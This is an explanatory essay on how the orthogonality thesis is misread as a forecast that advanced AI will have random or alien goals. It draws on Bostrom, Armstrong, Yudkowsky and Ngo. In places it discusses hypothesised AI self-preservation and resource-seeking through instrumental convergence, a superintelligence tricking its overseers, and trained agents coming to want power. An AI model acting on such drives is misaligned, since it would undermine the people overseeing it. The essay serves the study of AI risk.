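# Misreadings of the orthogonality thesis as a forecast of random or alien AI goals

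## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what a forecast would claim

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals an intelligent machine could have, but many readers mistake it for a prediction that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will want something random or inhuman, such as to turn the world into paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that intelligence at almost any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal".

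By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, roughly the ability to find actions that bring about a given result. The definition leaves out conscience and any sense of what is worth doing. To show how narrow it is, Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that. His argument required only that the man could still be a superb planner.

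A final goal is something an agent (any system that acts to bring things about) pursues for its own sake. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung contrasts final goals with money, which people want for the things it buys.

Readers most often drop the phrase "in principle". Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles, or "orthogonal". Each point represents a logically possible agent, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. Bostrom added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence (a mind far better at reasoning than any human) a chosen goal might be hard in practice. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

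The thesis is a response to the assumption that a smart enough machine must turn out kind. Stuart Armstrong defended it at length against that assumption in *General Purpose Intelligence*. An earlier forum version of the paper phrased the assumption as a believer might: "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality".

### Weak and strong forms

In the reference entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, which others helped edit, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is that an agent with a goal such as making paperclips could exist. To support it, he supposes that aliens offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble asking how many paperclips each course of action would produce and looking for one that produced a lot. Yudkowsky argues that since an intelligent mind can answer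 those questions for pay, some possible mind answers them without pay because it wants paperclips.

The strong form adds that the agent need be no more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. Some goals are hopeless for any agent. Yudkowsky's example is making a certain cryptographic code, computed from the state of the entire universe, come out as zero as often as possible, which people could not do even if they were paid to. Making paperclips is feasible, so the strong form rules out the idea that a paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would need a blind spot that hid from it how pointless paperclips are. A mind with such a blind spot might well lose to a mind without one. Jessica Taylor's *The obliqueness thesis* calls the two forms Weak Orthogonality and Strong Orthogonality.

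In the strong form, "no more complicated" describes the finished agent, which may be simple and still very hard to produce. The strong form therefore does not imply that all goals are equally easy to put into a machine. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily rework to want large diamonds out in the world. AIXI-tl is not a counterexample, because the thesis is about the whole space of possible designs. In Yudkowsky's words, it claims that "there exists at least one possible agent such that" the goal and the intelligence are combined. *Orthogonality*, a page of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instill than others, and that the thesis does not predict which.

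### Possibility, forecast and independence

Written out, the thesis is an existence claim:

According to the orthogonality thesis, there is a possible agent for nearly every combination of intelligence level and final goal.

The orthogonality thesis contains no claim about probability. To refute it, a critic would have to show that there is a whole class of ordinary goals that no highly intelligent agent could have. Armstrong explained that for even one goal to be impossible in this way, a human society that badly wanted to build a machine with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources.

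A forecast assigns a probability, P(*g* | high intelligence, *m*), that a system has goal *g* given that it is highly intelligent and that people built it by method *m*. This probability depends heavily on *m*. Bostrom listed some of the facts that could help specify *m*, such as who the designers are, what they want and whether they are competent enough to get it, or whether the machine began as a digital copy of a human brain and kept some of the human's motives.

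A forecast that gives a bad goal any chance above zero implies that the goal is possible, but the goal's being possible doesn't imply any particular chance. In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Luke Marks (2024) gives the example that a species that worked toward its own extinction is possible, but nobody should expect natural selection to produce one.

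One can therefore consistently accept the thesis and reject a forecast of paperclip maximizers. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, does this. It accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among all possible minds, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such a goal would plausibly survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. It predicts that the winners of that competition would pursue intelligence for its own sake, a goal that would be strange by human standards but hardly random.

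Statistical independence is a different claim from the orthogonality thesis, though the word "orthogonal" makes the two easy to confuse. Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. For goals and intelligence, this means that P(*g* | *i*) = P(*g*) for every goal and every level of intelligence, across some population of agents. Perpendicular axes don't imply independence. A chart of people's heights and weights has perpendicular axes, and a very tall person who weighs very little is possible, but the dots slope upward because taller people tend to weigh more. When *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes intelligence and final goals as "logically independent", it means that a superintelligence with a catastrophic goal involves no contradiction, just as a very tall, light person involves none.

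Bostrom's exceptions to the thesis mean that intelligence and goals are not statistically independent. If a very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal in memory, then anyone who learns that a system is very simple should think it less likely to have a complicated goal.

Some objections to the thesis are directed at a different claim, that intelligence and values are independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation of intelligence from values, whereas what a living organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If that is right, ability and values go together in animals, and perhaps in machines, but an agent with great ability and a bizarre goal could still be possible.

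The same confusion can lead people worried about AI to near-certainty of disaster. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes theoretical possibility, likelihood and independence, and describes how independence becomes an argument for doom. If goals are independent of intelligence, and if goals compatible with human existence make up only a tiny part of the space of all goals, then a "randomly sampled superintelligence" will almost certainly be hostile to human life. Independence alone does not support this conclusion, because it requires only that the probability of each goal be the same at every level of intelligence, whatever that probability is. The argument also has to assume that goals are drawn roughly evenly from the whole space, which is a substantial claim about how people build AI.

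### A worked example

Take three levels of intelligence and four final goals, of which the last three are Bostrom's own examples.

| Intelligence | Human welfare | Paperclips | Digits of pi | Counting grains of sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat below human | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Human | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Far above human | possible | possible | possible | possible |

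The orthogonality thesis, for this small world, is the claim that all twelve cells read "possible".

Three hypothetical companies build machines. The first draws each machine's goal from four slips of paper in a hat, regardless of the machine's intelligence. The second wants machines that care about human welfare, and its method works better the more the machines understand. The third rewards its machines for something only loosely tied to human welfare, and its smarter machines are better at exploiting the difference. The next table gives invented probabilities that each company ends up with a friendly goal, which here means human welfare.

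| Way of building | Somewhat below human | Human | Far above human | Goals independent of intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from a hat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| Method that improves with understanding | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.97 | no |
| Loosely tied reward | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | no |

At the top level, the chances of a friendly goal are 0.25, 0.97 and 0.01. The thesis is true in all three cases because nothing a company does can empty a cell of the first table. Someone who knows only that the thesis is true has no reason to expect one of these numbers over another. The thesis would still be true even if a company had no chance of producing a friendly machine, provided that some other method could produce one.

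Of these cases, only the hat makes a machine's goal independent of its intelligence. But a company could also give its machines a 0.97 probability of being friendly at every level of intelligence, with the other 0.03 divided among the other goals in the same way at each level. The machines' goals would then be independent of their intelligence, even though nearly all of the machines would be friendly.

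Some people hold views that resemble the second and third companies. Dung's paper discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's proposal that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. Dung reads this as making a superintelligence "very likely, although not necessarily" moral. Dung grants that this conclusion is strictly compatible with the thesis, but notes that it conflicts with the thesis's spirit and would undermine arguments that AI threatens human survival. At the pessimistic end, the supplement to If Anyone Builds It claims that current training makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences especially easy to instill. The same passage describes this point as unrelated to orthogonality.

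The thesis does bear on forecasts in one respect, because it rules out being certain of a system's goals on the basis of its intelligence alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it as saying that training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Someone who accepts this may still have excellent grounds for assigning a probability of 0.97 to such a goal, but those grounds have to come from how people build the system. Armstrong accordingly thought that the thesis served AI designers mainly as a warning. In his view, a specific team would build the first AIs with specific methods, and would probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals.

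### What training is

Developers shape current AI systems through training rather than by writing final goals into them by hand. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step until its outputs score well. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's outputs based partly on human judgments, and each adjustment makes high-scoring outputs a little more likely. The model's tendencies result from a great many such adjustments.

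Dung sees reinforcement learning as some evidence that goals and ability can vary independently in practice as well as in principle, because people can train a system to excel at almost any reward function (the rule that assigns rewards), as long as rewards are not too rare. Dung leaves open whether this extends to the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence. Dung also treats the reward function as determining the system's final goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* casts doubt on that step, arguing that a reward signal can shape a mind without becoming what the mind wants.

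### Three senses of "random"

People who read the thesis as a forecast often call the predicted goals "random" or "arbitrary", but they can mean different things by these words.

People who call an AI's goal random may mean that chance picked it, as in a draw from a hat. That is a strong claim about probabilities. Training favors some tendencies over others, so its results need not be equally likely, even when nobody can predict them.

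They may instead mean that the makers did not intend the goal. Dung mentions video-game systems that found ways to collect points without playing the game properly, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. The designers did not want this behavior, but it was not a matter of luck, because the reward function favored it. Armstrong describes a similar case in which programmers install exactly the goal they had in mind and later realize it was not the one they really wanted.

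People may also call a goal random because it looks pointless to humans. Bostrom writes of goals "as bizarre by our lights" as counting sand. Somebody could give a machine such a goal on purpose, for example by setting out to build a paperclip maximizer, and Bostrom thought that simple goals like that would be easier to build into a machine than human values. A goal picked by chance, meanwhile, could turn out to be human welfare, which few people would find pointless.

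The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence could have goals that seem pointless to humans, and it makes no claim that goals are set by chance. The word "arbitrary" can obscure this, because philosophers use it to mean "any you like", without implying chance. *Architectural Wisdom* uses it this way when it states that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals. Someone who takes the word to mean "random" will read that sentence as a forecast.

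## Bostrom's and Armstrong's own wording

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in two ways that are not obviously equivalent. He first called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He then wrote "in other words" and gave the standard definition, which uses the phrase "could in principle". That phrase concerns what is possible. "Freely vary" is looser, because it can mean that no combination is excluded, but it can also suggest a population of agents in which goals are statistically independent of intelligence.

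The sentences around the definition favor reading the thesis as a claim about what is possible. Bostrom's graph of "logically possible" agents cannot show which combinations of intelligence and goals are common.

Bostrom also chose his verbs carefully when he compared an AI with an intelligent alien. He thought it reasonable to expect the alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, because evolution would have shaped it. He gave no such history for the AI, and wrote only about what it might lack. An artificial mind, he wrote, "need not care intrinsically about any of those things".

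Bostrom says the thesis does not rule out predicting what a particular AI will do. One can look at its designers or, if it copies a human brain, at that person. One can also rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An observer could then predict some of a superintelligence's intermediate aims while knowing almost nothing about its final goal. None of these methods involves inferring a final goal from the machine's level of intelligence.

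The most explicit limit on the thesis is in the paper's fourth footnote. Bostrom explained there that the thesis makes almost any combination of goal and intelligence "logically possible", but does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal", even if people already know how to build the intelligence. The thesis therefore cannot be used to show that engineers will manage to make a superintelligence kind, or that a paperclip maximizer would be simple to build. But the footnote is about difficulty, and Bostrom did not add that the thesis leaves the probability of each goal open, which would have explicitly ruled out reading it as a forecast.

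### The remark about simple goals

Just before stating the thesis, Bostrom made a different kind of claim, about ease rather than possibility. After describing AIs that want only to count sand, compute pi or make paperclips, he wrote that "it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values. He repeated the point in the paper's conclusion, writing that building a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" than building one that values human welfare.

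Bostrom put "no less possible" and "probably technically easier" in one sentence, so a reader can easily take them for a single claim. Only the first follows from the thesis. The second is a claim about engineering, and it affects what people should expect because builders often take the easier way.

Armstrong defended the same thesis as Bostrom but leaned the other way on which goals would be easy to build. He thought human goals are the easiest for people to understand and "hence the easiest to try and implement in AI", and that designers would probably make their machines as human-like as they could. The two could agree about orthogonality and still differ on this question because the thesis does not settle it.

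### What changed in the 2014 book

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the thesis to a general audience. Its seventh chapter reuses much of the paper, with small changes that affect how readers are likely to interpret the thesis.

| Point | 2012 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | axes along which minds "can freely vary" | "independent variables" |
| Exceptions | "some weak constraints" | "some qualifications" |
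| Bizarre goals | possible "even (indeed especially)" for extremely intelligent agents | possible for artificial agents |
| Note on practical difficulty | footnote 4 | a note that only refers to Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers |
| A superintelligence that only computes pi | "probably technically easier" to build | "in fact technically a lot easier" to build |
| Goal of the first superintelligence | no statement | may be "random or reductionistic" |

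Some of these changes made a misreading less likely. The phrase "indeed especially" could suggest that smarter machines will have stranger goals, though Bostrom may have meant only that a smarter machine has the memory for more kinds of goal. The book omits that phrase and drops "freely vary" from the definition.

The book also stops calling the constraints weak. In the post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blogger who had earlier criticized that adjective welcomed its removal but objected to another change. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom asks readers not to let the exceptions obscure "the main idea", which in the book becomes the basic point about "the independence of intelligence and motivation". The blogger replied that the exceptions defeat this point, because a great many goals are too complicated for a great many minds, and many others undermine themselves. If "independence"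 means statistical independence, the objection succeeds. The blogger then suggested that Bostrom may have intended a milder claim, still about what is possible, that final goals could vary far more among possible intelligences than people would guess from knowing humans and animals.

Other changes encouraged the forecast reading. Many readers know the phrase "independent variables" from statistics. The summary that uses it mentions "some caveats" but omits "more or less" and "in principle", which both reappear in the formal definition two pages later. Bostrom then opened chapter 8 by calling the link between intelligence and final values "extremely loose", which is an odd way to describe a possibility. The link between height and weight, for example, would be loose only if tall people were often light, and one very tall, very light person would not be enough.

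The book also omits footnote 4, so the warning about the difficulty of giving a machine a chosen goal no longer appears beside the thesis in chapter 7. Bostrom does discuss that difficulty in later chapters.

### The "random or reductionistic" passage

In chapter 8, Bostrom outlines an argument that creating superintelligence could lead to human extinction by default. The first superintelligence might become more powerful than all its rivals combined, its final goal might have nothing to do with human welfare, and instrumental convergence would give it reasons to take resources that humans need.

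Bostrom argues that, because of the orthogonality thesis, people cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will value the things they associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. People might deliberately build a machine that values human welfare, but a machine that values only the digits of pi is no less possible and "technically a lot easier" to build. He concludes that the first superintelligence "may have some such random or reductionistic final goal" unless people make a special effort to prevent it.

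This is a forecast, though a hedged one. Bostrom introduces it with "This suggests", in a paragraph whose first words are about the orthogonality thesis, so a hurried reader will suppose that the thesis supports the forecast. Most of the support comes from the remark about ease, for which Bostrom had given reasons in chapter 7. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, and very hard to write one that measures human flourishing or global justice. Bostrom expected that a programmer who wanted the quickest route to a working AI, and who did not much care what it did, would choose the simple goal. Written out, the argument has three premises:

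1. Simple, pointless goals are easier for people to code, and for an AI to learn, than humane ones.
2. Programmers who make no special effort over goals will choose one that is easy to code.
3. High intelligence does not prevent a machine from having such a goal.

Only premise 3 comes from the orthogonality thesis. If it were false, a critic could reply that a machine with such a silly goal would outgrow it or would never become intelligent. But premise 3 alone gives no reason to expect a machine to pursue the digits of pi rather than human welfare. That reason comes from premises 1 and 2, which a critic can reject without rejecting the thesis. Those premises describe a programmer who writes the goal in code, whereas developers now shape AI systems by training. The thesis doesn't address whether training also favors simple, pointless goals.

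The word "random" adds to the confusion, because in Bostrom's scenario the programmer chooses the goal rather than picking it at random. "Some such" refers back to the digits of pi, so "random" here means pointless by human standards. Someone who read the sentence on its own would have little way of knowing this.

Critics have accused Bostrom of treating a possibility as a probability. The premise that would connect the two is in the text, but in chapter 8 it is only a few words between two dashes. Bostrom also conceded that the argument had "some loose ends" and then asked whether a project could shape the machine's values in time.

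### Armstrong's "extremely little constraint"

Armstrong introduced the word "orthogonal" with examples of famous scientists. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician, became a terrorist. Because very intelligent people have had such different morals, Armstrong called intelligence and ethics "orthogonal", meaning "varying independently of each other, to some extent". This is a rough statistical observation about real people. Armstrong then asked whether the relation would also hold for AI and quoted Bostrom's definition, which is about possible agents, so readers learn the statistical sense of the word before they reach Bostrom's.

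Armstrong soon made the thesis more exact, writing that "taken literally" it "is false". Much like Bostrom, he made exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to be usable, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He also declined to argue that intelligence and goals "can vary freely" in the sense of changing over time, since even defining this could be hard. He claimed only that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any other final goal.

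Armstrong did not think his arguments could prove this for the AIs people might actually build. For those, he proposed "a still weaker thesis", that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

Out of context, this sounds like the boldest sentence in the paper. Sasha Cooper discussed it in the Effective Altruism Forum essay that separates possibility, likelihood and independence. Cooper thought it most naturally meant that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations, but guessed that Armstrong meant only that very few pairings of intelligence and motivations are impossible.

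The guess is almost certainly right. Armstrong wrote "could have", and called the new thesis weaker than the claim that such agents can exist. A claim that all goals are about equally likely would be far stronger. The paper's history also supports this reading. In the earlier forum version, Armstrong argued that people able to build human-level AIs "could construct human-level AIs with more or less any final goals". The published paper replaces this with "extremely little constraint", the wording that sounds most like a forecast, as a concession that some goals may be beyond the builders' reach.

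### What a denier must hold

Armstrong also listed what anyone who denies the thesis has to believe. One item is that nobody can build an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, and choose the action that best served G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G, even if G were a goal that the denier thinks no superintelligence could have.

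Another item imagines a superintelligence that loves humanity. For a large enough reward afterward, it would work toward almost any goal for a day. Its owners could switch it off at the end of the day without giving it the reward, then start a fresh copy the next morning. A denier of the thesis must hold that people could build a program that does a day's work when it will stay on afterward, but not one that does the same work before being switched off. The denier must also believe that a superintelligence will always trick its overseers, however careful they are.

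These would be extraordinary beliefs, and the list works against someone who thinks a superintelligence must be good. But every item is a claim that something can never happen or will always happen, so someone who thinks superintelligences will very probably be good need not accept any of them. Cooper raised this objection, noting that all the items could be false even if the motivations of superintelligences were strongly correlated, as human motivations are.

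Armstrong's terms for the opposing views leave the same gap. "Incompleteness" is the view that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals in certain large categories. "Convergence" is the view that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Armstrong acknowledged that incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but argued mainly against convergence because that was often the view under discussion. Neither term covers the view that most superintelligences will have similar goals although others are possible, as with the second company in the earlier example, whose most intelligent machines had a 0.97 chance of being friendly.

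Armstrong came closest to predicting random goals in an aside about convergence. If designers will fail to give a machine the goal they want, Armstrong asked, why assume that all failures lead to the same few goals? "Random accidents or faulty implementation" might leave the machine with one of a much wider range. He used this point only to show that designers' failure is not an argument for convergence.

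The paper's conclusion goes further than its arguments. Armstrong wrote that there are "no shortcuts" to learning an agent's final goals, and that people cannot rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent. The arguments show that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, but they leave open whether it is evidence of morality. Good evidence would be a shortcut of sorts, and as Cooper pointed out, people rely on many things that are not certain.

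### The word "orthogonal"

Statisticians use "orthogonal" in a sense related to the geometric one. The covariance of two quantities X and Y, with means μ<sub>X</sub> and μ<sub>Y</sub>, is the average of (X − μ<sub>X</sub>)(Y − μ<sub>Y</sub>). If one treats the two deviations from the mean as vectors, or arrows, the covariance is zero exactly when the arrows are at right angles. Quantities with zero covariance are uncorrelated, so someone with statistical training has a good reason to hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated".

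Zero covariance is weaker than independence. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Y is the square of X, their covariance is zero even though X determines Y.

Correlation also requires numbers, and final goals have no natural order. For example, making paperclips ranks neither above nor below calculating digits of pi. One could score goals by how well humans would fare if a machine achieved them, then check whether the scores rise with intelligence, but Bostrom's definition includes no such score.

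Cooper called the name "orthogonality thesis" a poor choice. In two discussions Cooper read on a statistics question-and-answer site, the most popular comments explained "orthogonal" as "not correlated". Applied to AI, that interpretation suggests that a machine's intelligence gives no clue to its goals. Small polls Cooper ran gave weak evidence that many readers understood the thesis this way. Cooper did not accuse Bostrom or Armstrong of trying to mislead anyone, but recommended using the name sparingly, if at all.

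One could reply that the texts are clear to anyone who reads them in full. Cooper partly agrees, calling the mistake reasonable only for people who have not read the papers carefully. Early readers of the book support this reply. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), John Danaher restated the thesis as the claim that almost any degree of intelligence is "compatible with almost any set of goals or motivations". Danaher also noted Bostrom's supposition that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable, overriding goals, and told readers that the words "could be" were significant. The blogger who objected to "independence", posting a day before Danaher, also ended with a claim about what is possible.

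The wording explains much of why people think that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Both authors used the language of independence, and Armstrong's first examples were statistical. The wording explains less of why people expect random goals. To reach that view, a reader has to take one hedged sentence from chapter 8, overlook its exception for cases where someone makes a special effort, and misunderstand "random". Neither author wrote that a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile, so readers who attribute that view to the thesis must have added it themselves or found it elsewhere.

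Many people encountered Bostrom's ideas in shorter pieces without the surrounding definitions. The website Afflictor reposted part of an adaptation that Bostrom made for the magazine *Slate*, including the comparison between an AI and an alien. A post on Oxford University Press's blog described how a paperclip maximizer might eliminate humanity, and added that "most possible final goals, it seems, would have similar implications". That sentence is about the proportion of possible goals that would be dangerous, but readers can easily mistake it for the probability that a real AI will have a dangerous goal.

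## The argument from the space of possible minds

Drawing the possibilities as a map makes it especially tempting to treat a share of them as a probability. Yudkowsky drew such a map in a 2008 essay. People often asked him what AIs would be like, and he called this a trick question. Humans form a natural group because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers a vastly larger range of minds with no common design. He compared the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

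Yudkowsky's diagram showed all of humanity as a tiny dot inside a large sphere of possible minds. Around the dot was an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which might be much smarter than people but would still count as people in some sense. A wider region held whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the sphere held even stranger minds. He argued that nobody should generalize about all possible minds. Someone who feels sure that no mind would want paperclips has probably imagined being such a mind and reported their own human reaction.

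Aaron Sloman published a paper on the structure of the space of possible minds in 1984, as Yampolskiy (2014) notes in *The Universe of Minds*. Yampolskiy treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. If minds are software, one can also count the possible designs of any given length.

### Designs a million bits long

In the reference entry on the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky lists several arguments, roughly from the oldest and weakest to the newest and strongest. The size of the space comes first. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

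1. Suppose that each mind design is a string of a million bits, each of them 0 or 1.
2. There are then 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible strings, a number with 301,030 digits.
3. "Some mind has property P" is true if even one of these designs has P, so it has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> chances to be true.
4. "No mind has property P" is false if even one design has P, so it has just as many chances to be false.

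P can be any property, such as being highly intelligent and wanting only paperclips. The 2008 essay used a length of a trillion bits, but the exact number matters little.

A large enough space of possible minds will almost certainly contain one with a given property, even if that property is extremely rare. Suppose each of *N* designs independently has a probability *p* of having the property. The probability that at least one has it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10<sup>100</sup> and *N* is 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, this probability is almost exactly 1, but the expected share of designs with the property is still one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

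The argument fails if *p* is exactly zero. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the reference entry, compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because "there are so many integers". No whole number does, even though there are infinitely many of them.

Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He replied to Geraschenko that the argument from size might be only an "intuition pump", which weakens a bad assumption without proving the alternative, and that it "doesn't finish the story". In a longer version of the entry, he observes that the same reasoning would apply to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A skeptic could grant that such minds are possible and still expect them to be weak, or "unlikely to occur in the actual real world". For that skeptic, the size of the space supports at most what Yudkowsky calls an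 "Ultraweak" version of the thesis. He relied on other arguments for the rest of the thesis, including the one about aliens who pay for paperclips.

### How a map becomes a lottery

Nothing in the four steps concerns who builds an AI or how. A forecast needs a further ingredient, a probability *q*(*d*) that people will build each design *d*:

Probability that the AI people build has property P = the sum of *q*(*d*) over every design *d* that has P.

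The three hypothetical companies described earlier have very different chances of building a friendly machine, but they would share the same map and differ only in *q*.

Yudkowsky's diagram shows regions of different sizes, but it cannot show *q*. A reader who wonders where in the diagram the first superintelligence will fall may imagine a point chosen at random, which would almost certainly miss the human dot. The phrase "chances to be true" may encourage this mistake because it sounds like a count of equally likely outcomes. In Yudkowsky's argument, each "chance" is one more design that might serve as an example.

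Talk of random minds also sounds plausible because it resembles talk of random people. LessWrong's reference page *Mind design space* notes that a random human will almost certainly have emotions such as anger, the usual senses and a language. "A random human" makes sense because there are billions of living people to pick from. There is no such population of possible minds, so "a random mind" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how probable each kind of mind is.

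Even if every design is equally likely, the probability of a friendly mind depends on what one decides to count. In most programming languages, a random string of bits is gibberish, so choosing uniformly among million-bit strings would almost never produce a mind. Choosing only among strings that work as minds would favor goals that take little space to write down. If one goal needs ten fewer bits than another, and those ten bits can take any value, the shorter goal appears in 1,024 times as many strings. Choosing uniformly among goals would remove that advantage.

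A forecaster cares about a much smaller region of the space of possible minds. When MinibearRex reposted the 2008 essay on LessWrong in 2012, as *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, a reader called stcredzero asked about the AIs that human civilization could practically discover or invent in the near term. The mix of goals in that set might be very different from the mix in the whole space.

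### The disclaimers and the two practical conclusions

The reference entry explicitly warns against treating the thesis as a forecast. The thesis requires only that at least one possible design exist for each goal, whatever the limits of particular architectures. Yudkowsky adds that it leaves open whether researchers would choose to make a paperclip maximizer or a nice AI, and neither warning specifies *q*.

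Yudkowsky even argues that the size of the space undermines the feeling that AIs are "a particular kind of alien mind" that will want particular things. Concluding from the map that AI will want something inhuman is the kind of generalization he drew it to discourage.

Draft notes in the longer version of the entry describe what a forecaster would have to add. "Pragmatic inevitability" is the claim that almost all methods humans could feasibly use would produce agents that behave as if they pursue some particular goal. "Implementation dependence" is the claim that feasible methods vary enough to produce both AIs that share human values and AIs that don't. Yudkowsky says that stories in which AIs "want" something usually assume pragmatic inevitability, and that implementation dependence defeats them. A prediction that AI will be hostile by default needs a similar premise about feasible methods,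 though it need not specify the particular goal.

Yudkowsky gives two practical reasons for caring about the thesis: it is possible to build a nice AI, and it is possible to fail, in which case the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". The second reason is a reply to people who think mistakes do not matter because a smart enough machine will correct its own goals, and is not an estimate of how often people will fail.

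The size of the space is not enough to support the first conclusion. A nice design might exist in it, but humans might still be unable to build it. The draft notes therefore list as a separate claim that at least one humanly feasible method lets its users choose the AI's goals.

Some researchers have doubted that a powerful AI can be made friendly to humans. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. Goals friendly to humans might not be among them. If so, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and people would have more to fear than if it were true. Critics who hope to calm fears by refuting the thesis therefore also have to show that the surviving goals are good.

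### Claims about training and claims about trained systems

In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Richard Ngo (2021) proposed separating possibility from likelihood by distinguishing "deployment claims", which are about finished AI systems, from training claims, which are about the processes that produce them. Ngo called Bostrom's thesis "a fairly weak claim" because it addresses which minds are logically possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

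Ngo drew on the "process orthogonality thesis", an idea from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel argued that people who used Bostrom's thesis to support claims about risk had also assumed that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate tasks. They spoke, for example, of "loading" a goal into a system that was already intelligent. In Ngo's more precise version, one part of the development process builds intelligence and another builds goals, and developers can change either part a great deal without much effect on how well the other works.

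Unlike Bostrom's thesis, this can be true of one method and false of another. Ngo's clearest example of a method for which it is true is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by exploring possible continuations and scoring the outcomes. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program becomes very good at losing. The chess computer Deep Blue is less flexible because its designers built in many rules of thumb specific to chess, which they would have had to replace to make it play well for a different objective.

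Ngo thought that typical machine learning separates the two jobs even less. A system that earns its rewards on a trivial task will never acquire complex skills, and if the training data are too limited, developers cannot instill some goals. Training a model on a large body of text first and shaping its goals afterward may be an exception, but Ngo considered it an open question how much the text would already have shaped those goals.

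He did not find the link between goals and intelligence reassuring. He predicted that agents trained on hard enough tasks in rich enough environments would come to want survival, resources, knowledge and power for their own sake, because agents that want these things perform better. This is a forecast of worrying final goals, but he based it on what training rewards, not on the number of possible minds.

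The boundary between training and deployment is not sharp. A commenter pointed out that the Go program KataGo keeps training while people use it, and Ngo agreed. *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* recommends naming the specific property of training or deployment that an argument depends on. Even so, Ngo's main point holds, because a forecast still has to draw on facts about how a system acquires its goals.

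### The distant planet

A commenter on the post defended reasoning from the space of minds. The commenter recalled that the classic arguments had answered people who thought a smarter AI would necessarily be good, or would harm nobody unless it hated them or its makers had programmed it to kill. Ngo replied that the arguments' proponents had jumped too far, from "other people are wrong" to "arguments for AI risk are right". He wrote that showing that something is possible is "very far from establishing that it's a 'default outcome'".

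The commenter answered that this depends on how much one knows. For example, you might know that someone has loaded a many-sided die marked with symbols, but not in whose favor. If you first believe that only one symbol brings disaster and then learn that all but one do, you should now expect disaster, even though the symbols are not equally likely.

This reasoning is sound under complete ignorance. If 99 of a die's 100 faces are bad and you have no idea which faces the loading favors, your probability of a bad roll should be 0.99, even if you don't believe the die is fair. But you need to know how many faces are bad to calculate this, and the calculation no longer applies once you learn something about the loading.

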